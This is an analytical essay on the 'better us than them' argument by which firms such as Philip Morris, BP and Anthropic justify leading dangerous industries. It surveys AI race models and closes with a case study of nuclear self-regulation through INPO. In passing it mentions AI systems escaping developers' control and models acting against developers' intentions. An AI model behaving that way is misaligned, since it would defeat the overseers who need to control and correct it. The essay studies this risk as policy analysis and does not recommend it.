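# Stewardship Claims: The Argument That a Responsible Firm Should Lead a Dangerous Industry

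## What does a firm claim when it says "better us than them"?

A stewardship claim is a firm's claim that a dangerous industry is safer with the firm in it, or leading it, than without the firm. Firms tend to make this claim when asked why they are in the business. If the claim is true, driving the firm out would leave people worse off, so regulators, investors and employees have good reason to check it.

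Firms in very different industries have made versions of this claim. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and the industry has since cited it as proof that operators can hold themselves to more than the law requires. DuPont, then the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, refrigerants that thin the ozone layer), announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them and later presented itself as the company that led its industry out of the business. Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro outside the United States, answered a call to stop selling cigarettes in its *Open Response to Letter of 14 September 2017* (2017) by saying that competitors would supply the same smokers and that it planned to replace cigarettes with smoke-free products.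 In *Positive action by industry needed on global climate change, BP says*, John Browne (1997), then BP's chief executive, argued that oil would remain the world's main energy source for the foreseeable future, and that BP therefore had to play "a positive and responsible part" in dealing with climate change. Anthropic, a frontier AI lab (a company whose AI models are among the most capable yet trained), describes itself in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) as making a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for safety-focused labs to be at the frontier than to leave it to others.

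### Five premises

Spelled out in full, the claim has five parts:

1. The activity will continue whether or not this firm takes part.
2. The firm is more careful than whoever would replace it.
3. Being in the lead lets the firm change how others behave.
4. The resulting gains in safety exceed the harm the firm itself adds.
5. The firm will stay careful when care becomes expensive.

PMI's letter shows how firms usually argue that the activity will continue. PMI put its share of the world cigarette market at about 15 percent, or some 150 million smokers, and said that if its brands vanished, competitors both lawful and illicit would "quickly step in to meet demand". This is a claim about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the firm stayed out, left or behaved differently. For a town's incinerator, the counterfactual is what would happen to the rubbish if the incinerator closed.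 The rubbish might go to a dirtier incinerator over the border or to a landfill, and people might start recycling some of it. Similarly, competitors might not replace all of PMI's sales. PMI itself expected "short-term turmoil on the market", and some smokers might quit during it, but PMI gave no estimate of how many.

When several firms each claim that a dangerous activity will go on without them, each points to the others as the reason. What each treats as outside its control is therefore partly the result of their combined decisions. Browne forecast that world oil consumption would rise from almost 73 million barrels a day to over 85 million within ten years. That demand came from a vast number of customers, and no single company could do much about it. A race among a handful of AI labs is more within the participants' control.

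Relative care compares the firm with the one that would actually replace it, which may be neither the worst firm in the industry nor the average one. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but grants that Anthropic's models are less misaligned (less prone to act against their developers' intentions) than OpenAI's. That is the right kind of evidence, though it covers only one rival and one kind of hazard. A firm can be the best in its industry at preventing accidents without being better than average at preventing misuse.

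A firm may not need to lead its industry to influence it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the company's approach a "race to the top". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, explains that this means showing by example that responsible practices are possible and letting market-like forces push competitors to adopt them, rather than building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz adds that, by Amodei's own admission, a firm can do this from second place. If so, a wish to influence the industry would justify being a serious competitor but not being first. A lead could still let the firm pause for a while and use its head start for safety work. According to CA23, this is Anthropic's real plan, and the head start will probably be less than a month.

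The firm also adds harm, which counts against any gains. Some of this harm comes directly from the firm's own accidents and products. The rest comes from the acceleration effect, which is the extra hazardous activity, or its earlier arrival, that the careful firm's presence causes. For example, a cautious new airline that opens a cheap route may get more people into the air, and may provoke a less cautious airline to open the same route sooner. Anthropic acknowledged this problem early. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that serious safety research needs the largest models, conceded that such research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called the trade-off "a balancing act". Critics doubt that Anthropic has struck the right balance. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported one group's finding that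 the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

Believing oneself the careful party can itself feed the acceleration. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The winner pays a cost $I$ and takes a prize worth $V$. If the system turns out unsafe, both sides suffer a loss $D$. A developer that trusts its own safety work puts its chance of a safe deployment at $\pi_{self}$ and its rival's at a lower $\pi_{rival}$. Leading is then worth $\pi_{self}V - (1-\pi_{self})D - I$. Following is worth $-(1-\pi_{rival})D$, because the follower gets none of the prize and still lives with the rival's risk. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage of going first:

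$$\pi_{self}V - I + D(\pi_{self} - \pi_{rival})$$

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose, with invented numbers, that deployment costs 10, catastrophe costs 50, and the developer rates itself 90 percent safe. If it thinks its rival is equally safe, it prefers to go first once the prize exceeds about 11. If it rates the rival 80 percent safe, that threshold drops to about 5.6. If catastrophe then costs 100 instead of 50, the developer prefers to go first for any prize above zero. So in this model, when a firm thinks it is safer than its rival, the more it fears disaster, the more eager it is to go first. Both firms can feel this way at the same time, although at most one of them can be right about being safer.

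The model assumes the continuation premise, since following means that the rival deploys, and neither side can choose a world where nobody does. Tan also assumes that the winner takes everything. The pressure to be first should be weaker where several firms share a market. The result doesn't make the belief false. If the firm really is safer, its going first lowers the risk compared with the rival going first on the same day. The harm comes from deploying earlier, because Tan lets the chance of a safe system grow with the time spent on safety research.

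The remaining question is whether the firm would stay careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. Anthropic raises a related worry in its safety framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever competitors did. Anthropic now reasons that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what others do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

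This may well be correct, and it is more candid than a promise the company would not keep. But it shows that the stewardship claim's premise about rivals tends to weaken its premise about pressure. The worse a firm believes its rivals to be, the stronger its case for staying in the race and the weaker its case for ever slowing down.

One remedy is a commitment device, which makes it hard or expensive for a firm to break its own promise later. A quarry owner might leave a deposit with the county, which keeps the money if he fails to refill the pit. Firms often make promises without such a device. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, in *If Philip Morris Is Serious About a…*, recalls a Philip Morris vice president who said in 1954 that if the company had any thought that its product harmed customers, "we would stop business tomorrow". It also recalls a chief executive who said in a 1997 deposition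 that he would "shut it down instantly" on evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Anthropic's policy was between these two cases. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, notes that many people had read the older policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", although Anthropic had always kept the power to revise it.

Binding a firm more tightly can leave outsiders knowing less than before if the rules penalize the firm for being honest. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, reports that Anthropic changed its rules partly because the old ones attached very expensive safeguards, or even a pause, to certain capability thresholds, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached them.

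The other remedy is to bind rivals to the same rules. Under industry self-regulation, firms set rules and enforce them on one another, with or without sanctions. For example, the dive shops in a town might check each other's air tanks and expel any shop that fails. Being careful would no longer put a shop at a disadvantage, because its competitors would have to be careful too. Anthropic's policy suggests a similar approach, with commitments that apply only if the company can be confident that competitors are doing the same, though it says the best route is probably third-party oversight of all relevant developers.

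### The weaker argument next door

The stewardship claim is easily mistaken for the inevitability argument, which is only that the harm would happen anyway because a competitor would do it. A short example is a PMI tweet that the anti-smoking site WhyQuit reproduces and uses as a title, *If we stopped selling cigarettes tomorrow, someone else would take our place*. PMI doesn't claim there to be better than its competitors, so the worst company in the industry could say the same thing just as truthfully.

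The inevitability argument assumes only that the activity will continue. It is a fair reply to a demand that one firm quit on its own, and where it holds, it suggests that campaigners should target the whole market. But it doesn't show that the firm's presence is beneficial. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds the same gap in arguments about nations. A country might race out of self-interest if it assumes that others are racing too and holds certain beliefs about what the winner gains. The claim that it morally ought to race also requires the assumption that its winning would be much better for the world.

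A firm that moves from one argument to the other therefore has more to prove. Market data may settle whether competitors would fill a gap, but the rest of the stewardship claim requires evidence about the safety of particular rivals, what caused them to change, and how the firm itself would behave in a future crisis. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole claim about a 33 percent chance. The premises are not independent, and some versions of the claim can do without one of them, so the figure only illustrates how several plausible premises can lead to a doubtful conclusion.

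### Three ways to be the better firm

Some firms claim to do good by displacement, taking business from less careful rivals instead of adding to the total. If a haulier with well-kept trucks wins a contract to carry explosives from one with bald tires, the same number of loads travel more safely. But if its low prices lead mines to order more explosives, the extra loads add new hazard. The displacement claim doesn't require the firm to influence others, but it depends heavily on the firm being more careful than its rivals and on the total not growing. To test it, one can check whether rivals shrink as the careful firm grows. Anthropic makes this kind of claim when it says it does not want to "cede that ground." Browne, by contrast, described solar power as adding to the total. He expected alternative energy to take a larger share of the market but insisted, "That is not instead of oil and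 gas; it is additional."

Other firms rely on the standard-setting effect, in which a careful firm makes its rivals less hazardous through its example, methods or lobbying. Even a small firm can have a large effect this way. Amodei gives an unusually concrete account of how this works, which Mowshowitz quotes. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies he or she turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in, which would lead competitors to overestimate how much it attracts recruits. The test for this version is whether rivals changed because the firm did, and that is hard to separate from the effects of regulation, lawsuits or an industry-wide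 scare.

The most ambitious firms say they will lead the industry out of the hazard altogether. This is in tension with the premise that the activity will continue, because the firm now predicts that the activity will end and offers to speed up the process. PMI's letter argued that people would still smoke if the company stopped selling cigarettes, but it also said that PMI might one day leave the cigarette business and that it expected at least 40 million of its customers to switch to its smoke-free products by 2025. Both claims can be true if smokers will switch but will not quit. They still need different evidence, and a firm can fall back on the modest claim whenever results for the ambitious one are disappointing. The obvious check is sales of the hazardous product, both the firm's own and the industry's.

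### What an outsider would need to ask

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the firm had stayed out of the industry, so testing the claim requires comparisons with rivals, with the years before the firm changed course, and with places where it did not operate.

A true claim and a false one may use the same words, so outsiders look for a costly signal, an action that a sincere firm would take but a pretender would find too expensive. A restaurant sends such a signal when it lets diners walk into the kitchen at any hour, because the visits do almost no harm if the kitchen is clean but could ruin the business if it is dirty. High spending alone does not distinguish a sincere firm from a pretender. PMI offered its spending as a measure of its seriousness, including over 70 percent of its research budget and 30 percent of its marketing and sales budget for products that made up 4 percent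 of its sales volume. But a company that merely wanted a second nicotine business alongside cigarettes might have spent just as much.

Forgone revenue is better evidence. Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, reports Amodei's examples, which include holding back the company's Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese state control. But such choices reveal little about the firm's character if it had to make them anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with bold stands at substantial cost alongside deeply disappointing conduct, and in the later essay he observes that circumstances sometimes force its choices in ways that are not obvious. Informed observers still disagree sharply. In November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's planned stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety announced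 in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement challenging the company's safety branding.

Even if the claim is true, it may not justify the firm's conduct, because it only compares the firm with a competitor, and the people who bear the remaining risk may never have agreed to either firm. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life on the ground that one can do it more safely than the competition, and whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. So8res does not claim to have a confident answer, but holds that a firm that takes on such a job also takes on a greater duty to do everything in its power to change the circumstances that seem to make the job necessary.

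## When does a careful firm in the lead reduce the total danger?

Whether a careful leading firm reduces the total danger depends on how danger adds up across the industry. Each cigarette does a little harm to whoever smokes it, so the industry's total harm grows with the number smoked. A reactor meltdown, or an AI system escaping its developers' control, is a single event that any one of several firms could cause. A careful firm can help in both kinds of industry, but in different ways, as two small models with illustrative numbers show.

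### Harm that adds up

Take an industry in which every firm does the same harm per unit sold, and set the total harm at 1. A more careful firm then enters and wins a share $s$ of the market. Let $c$ be its harm per unit relative to its rivals' original level. Let $k$ be the proportion by which its influence reduces the rivals' harm per unit, and $g$ the extra sales its presence causes, as a proportion of the original market. Total harm becomes

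$$R = (1+g)\,[\,s\,c + (1-s)(1-k)\,]$$

The firm reduces the danger if $R$ is below 1. Suppose it holds a quarter of the market, does half as much harm per unit as its rivals, and has no influence on them. The bracket comes to 0.125 + 0.75 = 0.875, so harm falls by an eighth if total sales stay the same. If the firm's presence makes the market grow by 14.3 percent, the growth cancels that reduction. If the firm also persuades its rivals to cut their harm per unit by a tenth, the bracket falls to 0.8, and the market can grow by 25 percent before total harm returns to its original level.

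A firm that has no influence on its rivals reduces harm only if it took more than a fraction $c$ of its sales from them. A firm that is half as harmful as its rivals must take more than half of its sales from them, and one that is 90 percent as harmful must take more than 90 percent. This is a hard test for a product that is only slightly safer. Market share affects how much good or harm the firm does, but not whether it passes the test.

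A careful firm might also make its rivals more dangerous, if they respond by cutting prices and skimping on precautions to pay for the cuts. If their harm per unit rises by 10 percent, the market can grow only 5.3 percent before the careful firm does net harm. If it rises by a sixth, the careful firm doesn't reduce total harm even if it adds no sales to the market.

The growth term $g$ compares sales with what they would have been without the firm, not with last year's sales. A smoker who would have quit, but buys the "better" brand instead, counts toward $g$ even if the total number of smokers is falling. The formula also doesn't account for when the harm occurs or who suffers it.

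### One catastrophe that any firm could cause

Suppose three firms each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance of at least one catastrophe is $1 - 0.98^3$, or 5.9 percent. A fourth firm, twice as careful as the others, could change that chance in several ways.

| Firms in the industry | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three at 2% | 5.9% |
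| Three at 2% and a fourth at 1% | 6.8% |
| Three at 1.67% and a fourth at 1% | 5.9% |
| Two at 2% and one at 1% | 4.9% |

If the careful firm joins the industry without changing anything else, it increases the total danger by adding its 1 percent risk to the risks from the other three firms. If it replaces one of them, the danger falls. If it replaces none of them, its influence on industry standards must cut each of the other firms' risk by one-sixth, from 2 percent to about 1.67 percent, to offset its own.

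The cigarette model requires the same cut of a firm that has a quarter of the market and takes no sales from rivals. The arithmetic is nearly the same when the probabilities are small. The industries differ in how easily a rival's danger shrinks when its customers leave. When a smoker changes brands, the old brand does less harm, but an AI lab that loses a fifth of its subscribers can still train its next model, and may train it sooner to win them back. So a careful lab can gain many customers without reducing its rivals' danger much.

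The assumption that firms fail independently also matters. If firms build similar systems by similar methods, one flaw could affect all of them. If the careful firm fails only when the others fail anyway, neither adding it nor substituting it for a rival changes the total danger. But similarity may also make firms hastier. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a race to the bottom, in which first-mover advantages lead firms to deploy too early, becomes more likely as their technologies become more correlated.

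Danger may also depend only on the most advanced firm. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose shared risk depends on how far the leader's technology exceeds a safety threshold, the level that current safety knowledge can handle. On that assumption, a careful firm adds no risk while it stays behind the leader. If it takes the lead, it determines the risk until the other firm passes it.

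### Racing with precautions as the price

The catastrophe model takes each firm's carefulness as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful competing teams would choose to be. In it, $n$ teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with 70 percent probability and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk because they never finish.

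A team receives 1 if it builds a working AI, $1 - e$ if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is the team's "enmity" toward rivals. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who succeeds, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth $e$ times the chance that the AI works. Against this, the team wins $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of $\mu/(en)$, so the probability of disaster is

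$$1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

as long as $\mu$ is less than $en$. Above that, teams choose total safety. With $\mu = 1$ and full enmity, two teams run a 50 percent risk and five teams run an 80 percent risk. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams choose total safety and five teams run a 60 percent risk. A higher $\mu$ also makes the race safer, because skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less.

More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and $\mu = 2$, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. Extra teams add danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters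 a great deal. In that case, more teams make it less likely that a weak and reckless one wins.

The version with public capabilities is the most relevant to a stewardship claim. The strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.25 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.25 and has a 75 percent chance of causing a disaster. If a new lab enters and comes within 0.1 of the leader, the leader lowers its safety to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent, even though the newcomer never wins. If the newcomer instead goes ahead by 1, the race becomes completely safe. So a larger lead reduces the danger, whichever team holds it.

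This assumes that the newcomer would cut corners like everyone else. If rivals knew that it would never give up any safety, its score would be a full point below its capability, and a leader would usually have little to fear from it. A firm's motives also matter, because enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's *working* AI. A firm may have no enmity if it fears only its rivals' accidents, but a lot if it distrusts what they would do with a safe AI. Fear of accidents drives the racing in Tan's model, where each developer can think its rival less safe than itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all teams have the same enmity and know the same kinds of things, so the model cannot include a firm that really is more conscientious than the rest.

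The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In the thread *AI arms race* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, commenters suggested that AI may have to be safe in some respects to work in the real world at all. One also proposed adding a government regulator. When precautions make a product work better, rivals have their own reasons to adopt them, so a careful leader is less necessary.

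### What rivals do when one firm holds back

Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, so no team can respond to a rival's restraint. Later models allow a response, and their results differ on how much a single careful firm can achieve.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, the economists find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. They also find that a government project that puts safety first could improve outcomes in some circumstances. That finding comes close to a defense of careful entry, but the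 entrant is public and doesn't have to win customers to survive.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one lab's restraint might reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three labs race from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain, and a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. In the baseline, all three put half of their computing power into capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one lab cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two cut their shares from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability falls to 57 percent. If a rule held all three labs to the same near-zero share, the probability would fall to 6 percent. One lab's restraint achieves 27 percent of the reduction that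 the rule would.

Gan's figures describe a scenario, since the 75 percent is a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project and Gan set the strength of the commercial contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The qualitative result is more useful. When one lab slows a little, its rivals slow too only if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times what each lab keeps, and with four, more than eight times. Below those thresholds, the rivals speed up. Restraint is therefore more likely to spread between two labs than in a crowded field, which is a problem for a firm whose entry made the field more crowded.

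Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms has a different catch, because the leader gets cooperation by giving up its lead. It can pause or slow to the pace of safety progress until its rival catches up, after which both advance no faster than safety does. If the danger is great enough, this is in the leader's own interest. If the danger is too small, both firms race, and in between either outcome is possible. In one worked example from that middle range, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races from the start, a small difference but enough to make it race.

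A follower might not slow down either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe moves. Players responded to their opponent's earlier moves, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Companies may behave differently from people in an experiment, but the result suggests that a careful firm's lead could make its rivals less careful.

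Whether rivals reciprocate also depends on what they can see. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 warning concerned information about how strong each team was. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers whether each firm can see that its rival has stopped. If firms see this at once, and each knows the other is rational, the race doesn't go beyond a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If the news travels too slowly, the firms may race until disaster is certain. Faster news isn't always better, since it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. These results are compatible with the 2013 finding, since letting rivals verify that a lab has paused may end a race even though publishing how capable its models are may intensify one.

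Even if rivals copy a safety standard, it may reduce the danger less than it seems to, because they may also speed up. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs also raise the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. If a rule also limited speed, the same safety share would reduce the probability to 4.1 percent. An estimate of the standard-setting effect therefore has to include how fast rivals move as well as which precautions they adopt.

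### Restraint that forestalls a law

A firm may also raise its standards to keep the government from imposing stricter ones. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), consumers must spend effort and money organizing and lobbying to get regulation. Firms can deter them by cleaning up voluntarily, which reduces what consumers would gain from a law.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth 10 to consumers and that winning it would cost them 4. If firms do nothing, consumers will campaign for the law and end up with 6. If firms voluntarily make improvements worth 6, the law would add only 4, which just covers the cost of winning it. Consumers then have no reason to campaign. They still end up with 6, and firms avoid the strictest requirements. Maxwell and colleagues derive conditions under which such voluntary action leaves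 some better off and nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are counted.

The public gets a poor deal when people find it hard to organize, because firms then need to offer less restraint. In the example, if organizing costs 9 instead of 4, firms need to volunteer only 1. People who suffer the harm but have no part in the political contest, such as foreigners or future generations, lose the extra protection the law would have given them and save nothing on lobbying.

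Maxwell and colleagues also tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Where membership rose, firms reduced their releases. If the threat caused the reductions, some of the credit for a responsible company's standards belongs to the people who were threatening it with a law. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon describes another possible explanation for voluntary restraint, a "win/win" in which pollution is a symptom of inefficient production and reducing it also cuts costs. In that case, rivals may follow without any threat.

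Voluntary standards can weaken the demand for law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found, in experiments with voters, activists and government officials, that relatively modest voluntary environmental programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, which is the outcome a standard-setting firm hopes for.

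Suppose a law that would cut rivals' hazard by 40 percent has an even chance of passing, so the expected cut is 20 percent. A careful firm then persuades its rivals to adopt a voluntary code that cuts their hazard by 10 percent, but the code lowers the law's chance of passing to 20 percent. The expected cut falls to 16 percent, so the public is less safe even though the firm has improved its rivals' behavior. If the law had little chance of passing anyway, the same code would be a clear gain.

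Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out, however, that racing firms may favor common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. In these models, the best use of a careful firm's position is to lobby for binding rules on itself and its rivals, provided the rules cover what makes the race dangerous. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and covers safety controls and audits but not speed. Gan concludes that in the model it would not slow the race, though its audits could still lower the risk somewhat.

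### Research that only a leader can do

The two illustrative models include the careful firm's own hazard and its effect on rivals' conduct, but not what the firm might discover. That omission matters if Anthropic is right that serious safety research needs the largest models. If a careful fourth firm found a technique that cut each rival's risk from 2 percent to 1.6 percent, the total in the catastrophe model would be 5.7 percent, slightly lower than without the firm, so the discovery alone would justify its entry.

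A safety technique found by the leading firm reduces the total danger only if the firm shares it, its rivals use it, and nobody else was about to find it. The firm must also have needed its lead to find the technique. Access to a model near the frontier may be enough, and a firm can have that without being first. Outside researchers can have it too, if developers give them access.

Gan's model comes closest to including such research. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces the danger at every later stage. A year of research cuts the danger to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Slowing down helps because it gives labs more time to learn. If they learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would make things worse in Gan's scenario, since labs would spend longer with dangerous models in use. The equations allow safety research to become more productive as models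 improve, which is the main argument for being at the frontier, but Gan holds its productivity constant in the calculations. If it did rise, labs would learn more from a month's pause with an advanced model than from a month's delay at the start. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a leader's discoveries have no effect.

In Gan's scenario, labs respond to better safety research as they do to stricter standards, by speeding up. Making safety research a quarter more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent.

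A leader's safety discoveries also have to make up for any time its presence takes away from everyone else. At Gan's assumed rate of learning, reaching each level of capability six months earlier means reaching it with about half a unit less safety knowledge, which makes the danger at that level roughly two-thirds higher. A lab that brought the frontier forward by six months would have to discover about as much as the whole field learns in that time just to replace the lost knowledge.

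## Did nuclear operators earn the right to police themselves?

American nuclear power is probably the best example of careful firms making careless ones safer. It is also a fairly clean test, because the careful firms did not expand the industry. Wallace (2011), a former nuclear executive, counts 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new license after the accident at Three Mile Island in the presentation *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*. If the better operators reduced the total danger, they did so by changing how existing plants ran.

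The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 was a partial meltdown that better communication between utilities might have prevented. Devanney, a pro-nuclear critic of US reactor regulation, points out that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had suffered essentially the same failure 18 months earlier. A shift supervisor there worked out what was happening and prevented any damage, but nobody passed the lesson on. The operators at Three Mile Island didn't know they only had to isolate a safety valve that had stuck open.

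The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident recommended restructuring the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as a new agency that would set strict standards. The presidential commission also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

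### Why each operator depended on the worst one

Walter McCarthy, then chief executive of Detroit Edison, told his fellow executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain why this was true of reactors and not of banks. Electricity can come from other sources, so a government can close the whole nuclear industry after one accident, while few governments could close every bank.

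Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 careful utilities each have a 0.1 percent chance of a serious accident in a year and one careless utility has a 2 percent chance. If any accident would ruin them all, each careful utility faces a 4.4 percent chance of ruin, almost none of it from its own plants. If the 25 careful utilities all halve their own risk, that chance falls to 3.2 percent. If they instead bring the careless one up to their standard, it falls to 2.6 percent. The careful utilities therefore have a reason to send their best engineers to a competitor's plant.

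The law reinforced this dependence. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) describes how Congress in 1957 limited the industry's liability for a nuclear accident and set up a system to guarantee compensation within that limit. Later amendments made the operators of large reactors share the cost. If claims exceed the insurance on the damaged plant, every operator pays a retrospective premium, up to a fixed maximum per reactor. For example, if claims exceeded the insurance by $5 billion and the industry had 100 reactors, operators would owe $50 million per reactor. Devanney writes that the utilities did not fully grasp until after Three Mile Island that they were insuring one another.

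The limit on liability weakens the incentive for safety, because the industry doesn't pay for harm beyond it. A shared interest in safety also isn't enough to produce cooperation, since each utility would prefer the others to do the work. In the 2015 presentation *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), says INPO's founders dealt with this through an ultimatum that made membership mandatory, and that one strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, drove the effort.

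### How INPO puts pressure on a weak plant

The most detailed account of INPO's methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, and evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. The process worked as follows:

1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying data from the site and two weeks on the site itself. About a third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are employees of other utilities who join for that one inspection.
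2. The team reviews its findings, and INPO gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. The detailed report goes only to the plant's own managers and chief executive.
3. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives of all the utilities in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown.
4. At a larger dinner, INPO publicly congratulates only the plants with a 1.
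5. INPO follows up on weak plants and arranges help from stronger ones. If it finds serious problems, it notifies the NRC.

In an interview with the political scientist Joseph Rees, which Taylor and Wolak quote, one chief executive called this "management by embarrassment". He said the executives with the best grades "puff up", and by the time the president reaches the fours and fives, "those guys are feeling rather uneasy". The pressure works partly because few plants get bad grades. At the time of the commission's study, about 40 percent of plants had a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

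Utilities have a financial reason to cooperate with INPO, as well as a wish to avoid embarrassment. They insure their own plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose staff may look at INPO's grades but not copy them. The insurer charges lower premiums to plants with top grades. No utility has tried to leave INPO. One that did would have to show that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and would probably face a discussion about losing its coverage.

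INPO became more secretive because sharing its reports widely had made them less honest. It originally sent its evaluations to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of these reports and found them so tactful that he concluded the inspectors were "pulling their punches" to protect nervous chief executives. INPO then restricted the full reports to each plant's owner, and Ellis later testified that discussions became more candid. The restriction also means that the public cannot check the grades.

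INPO's founders faced a similar trade-off over its board. Taylor and Wolak report that the original plan was for directors from outside the industry, but the founders decided that operators wouldn't accept such a board as legitimate and filled it with utility executives instead. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, has questioned whether an inspector can be impartial when the companies it inspects fund it.

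INPO's reputation for toughness comes largely from its dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors began reporting pervasive problems in December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, kept resisting despite further evaluations, a stern letter and a private meeting between INPO's president and the company's executives. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 the company's top managers lost their jobs.

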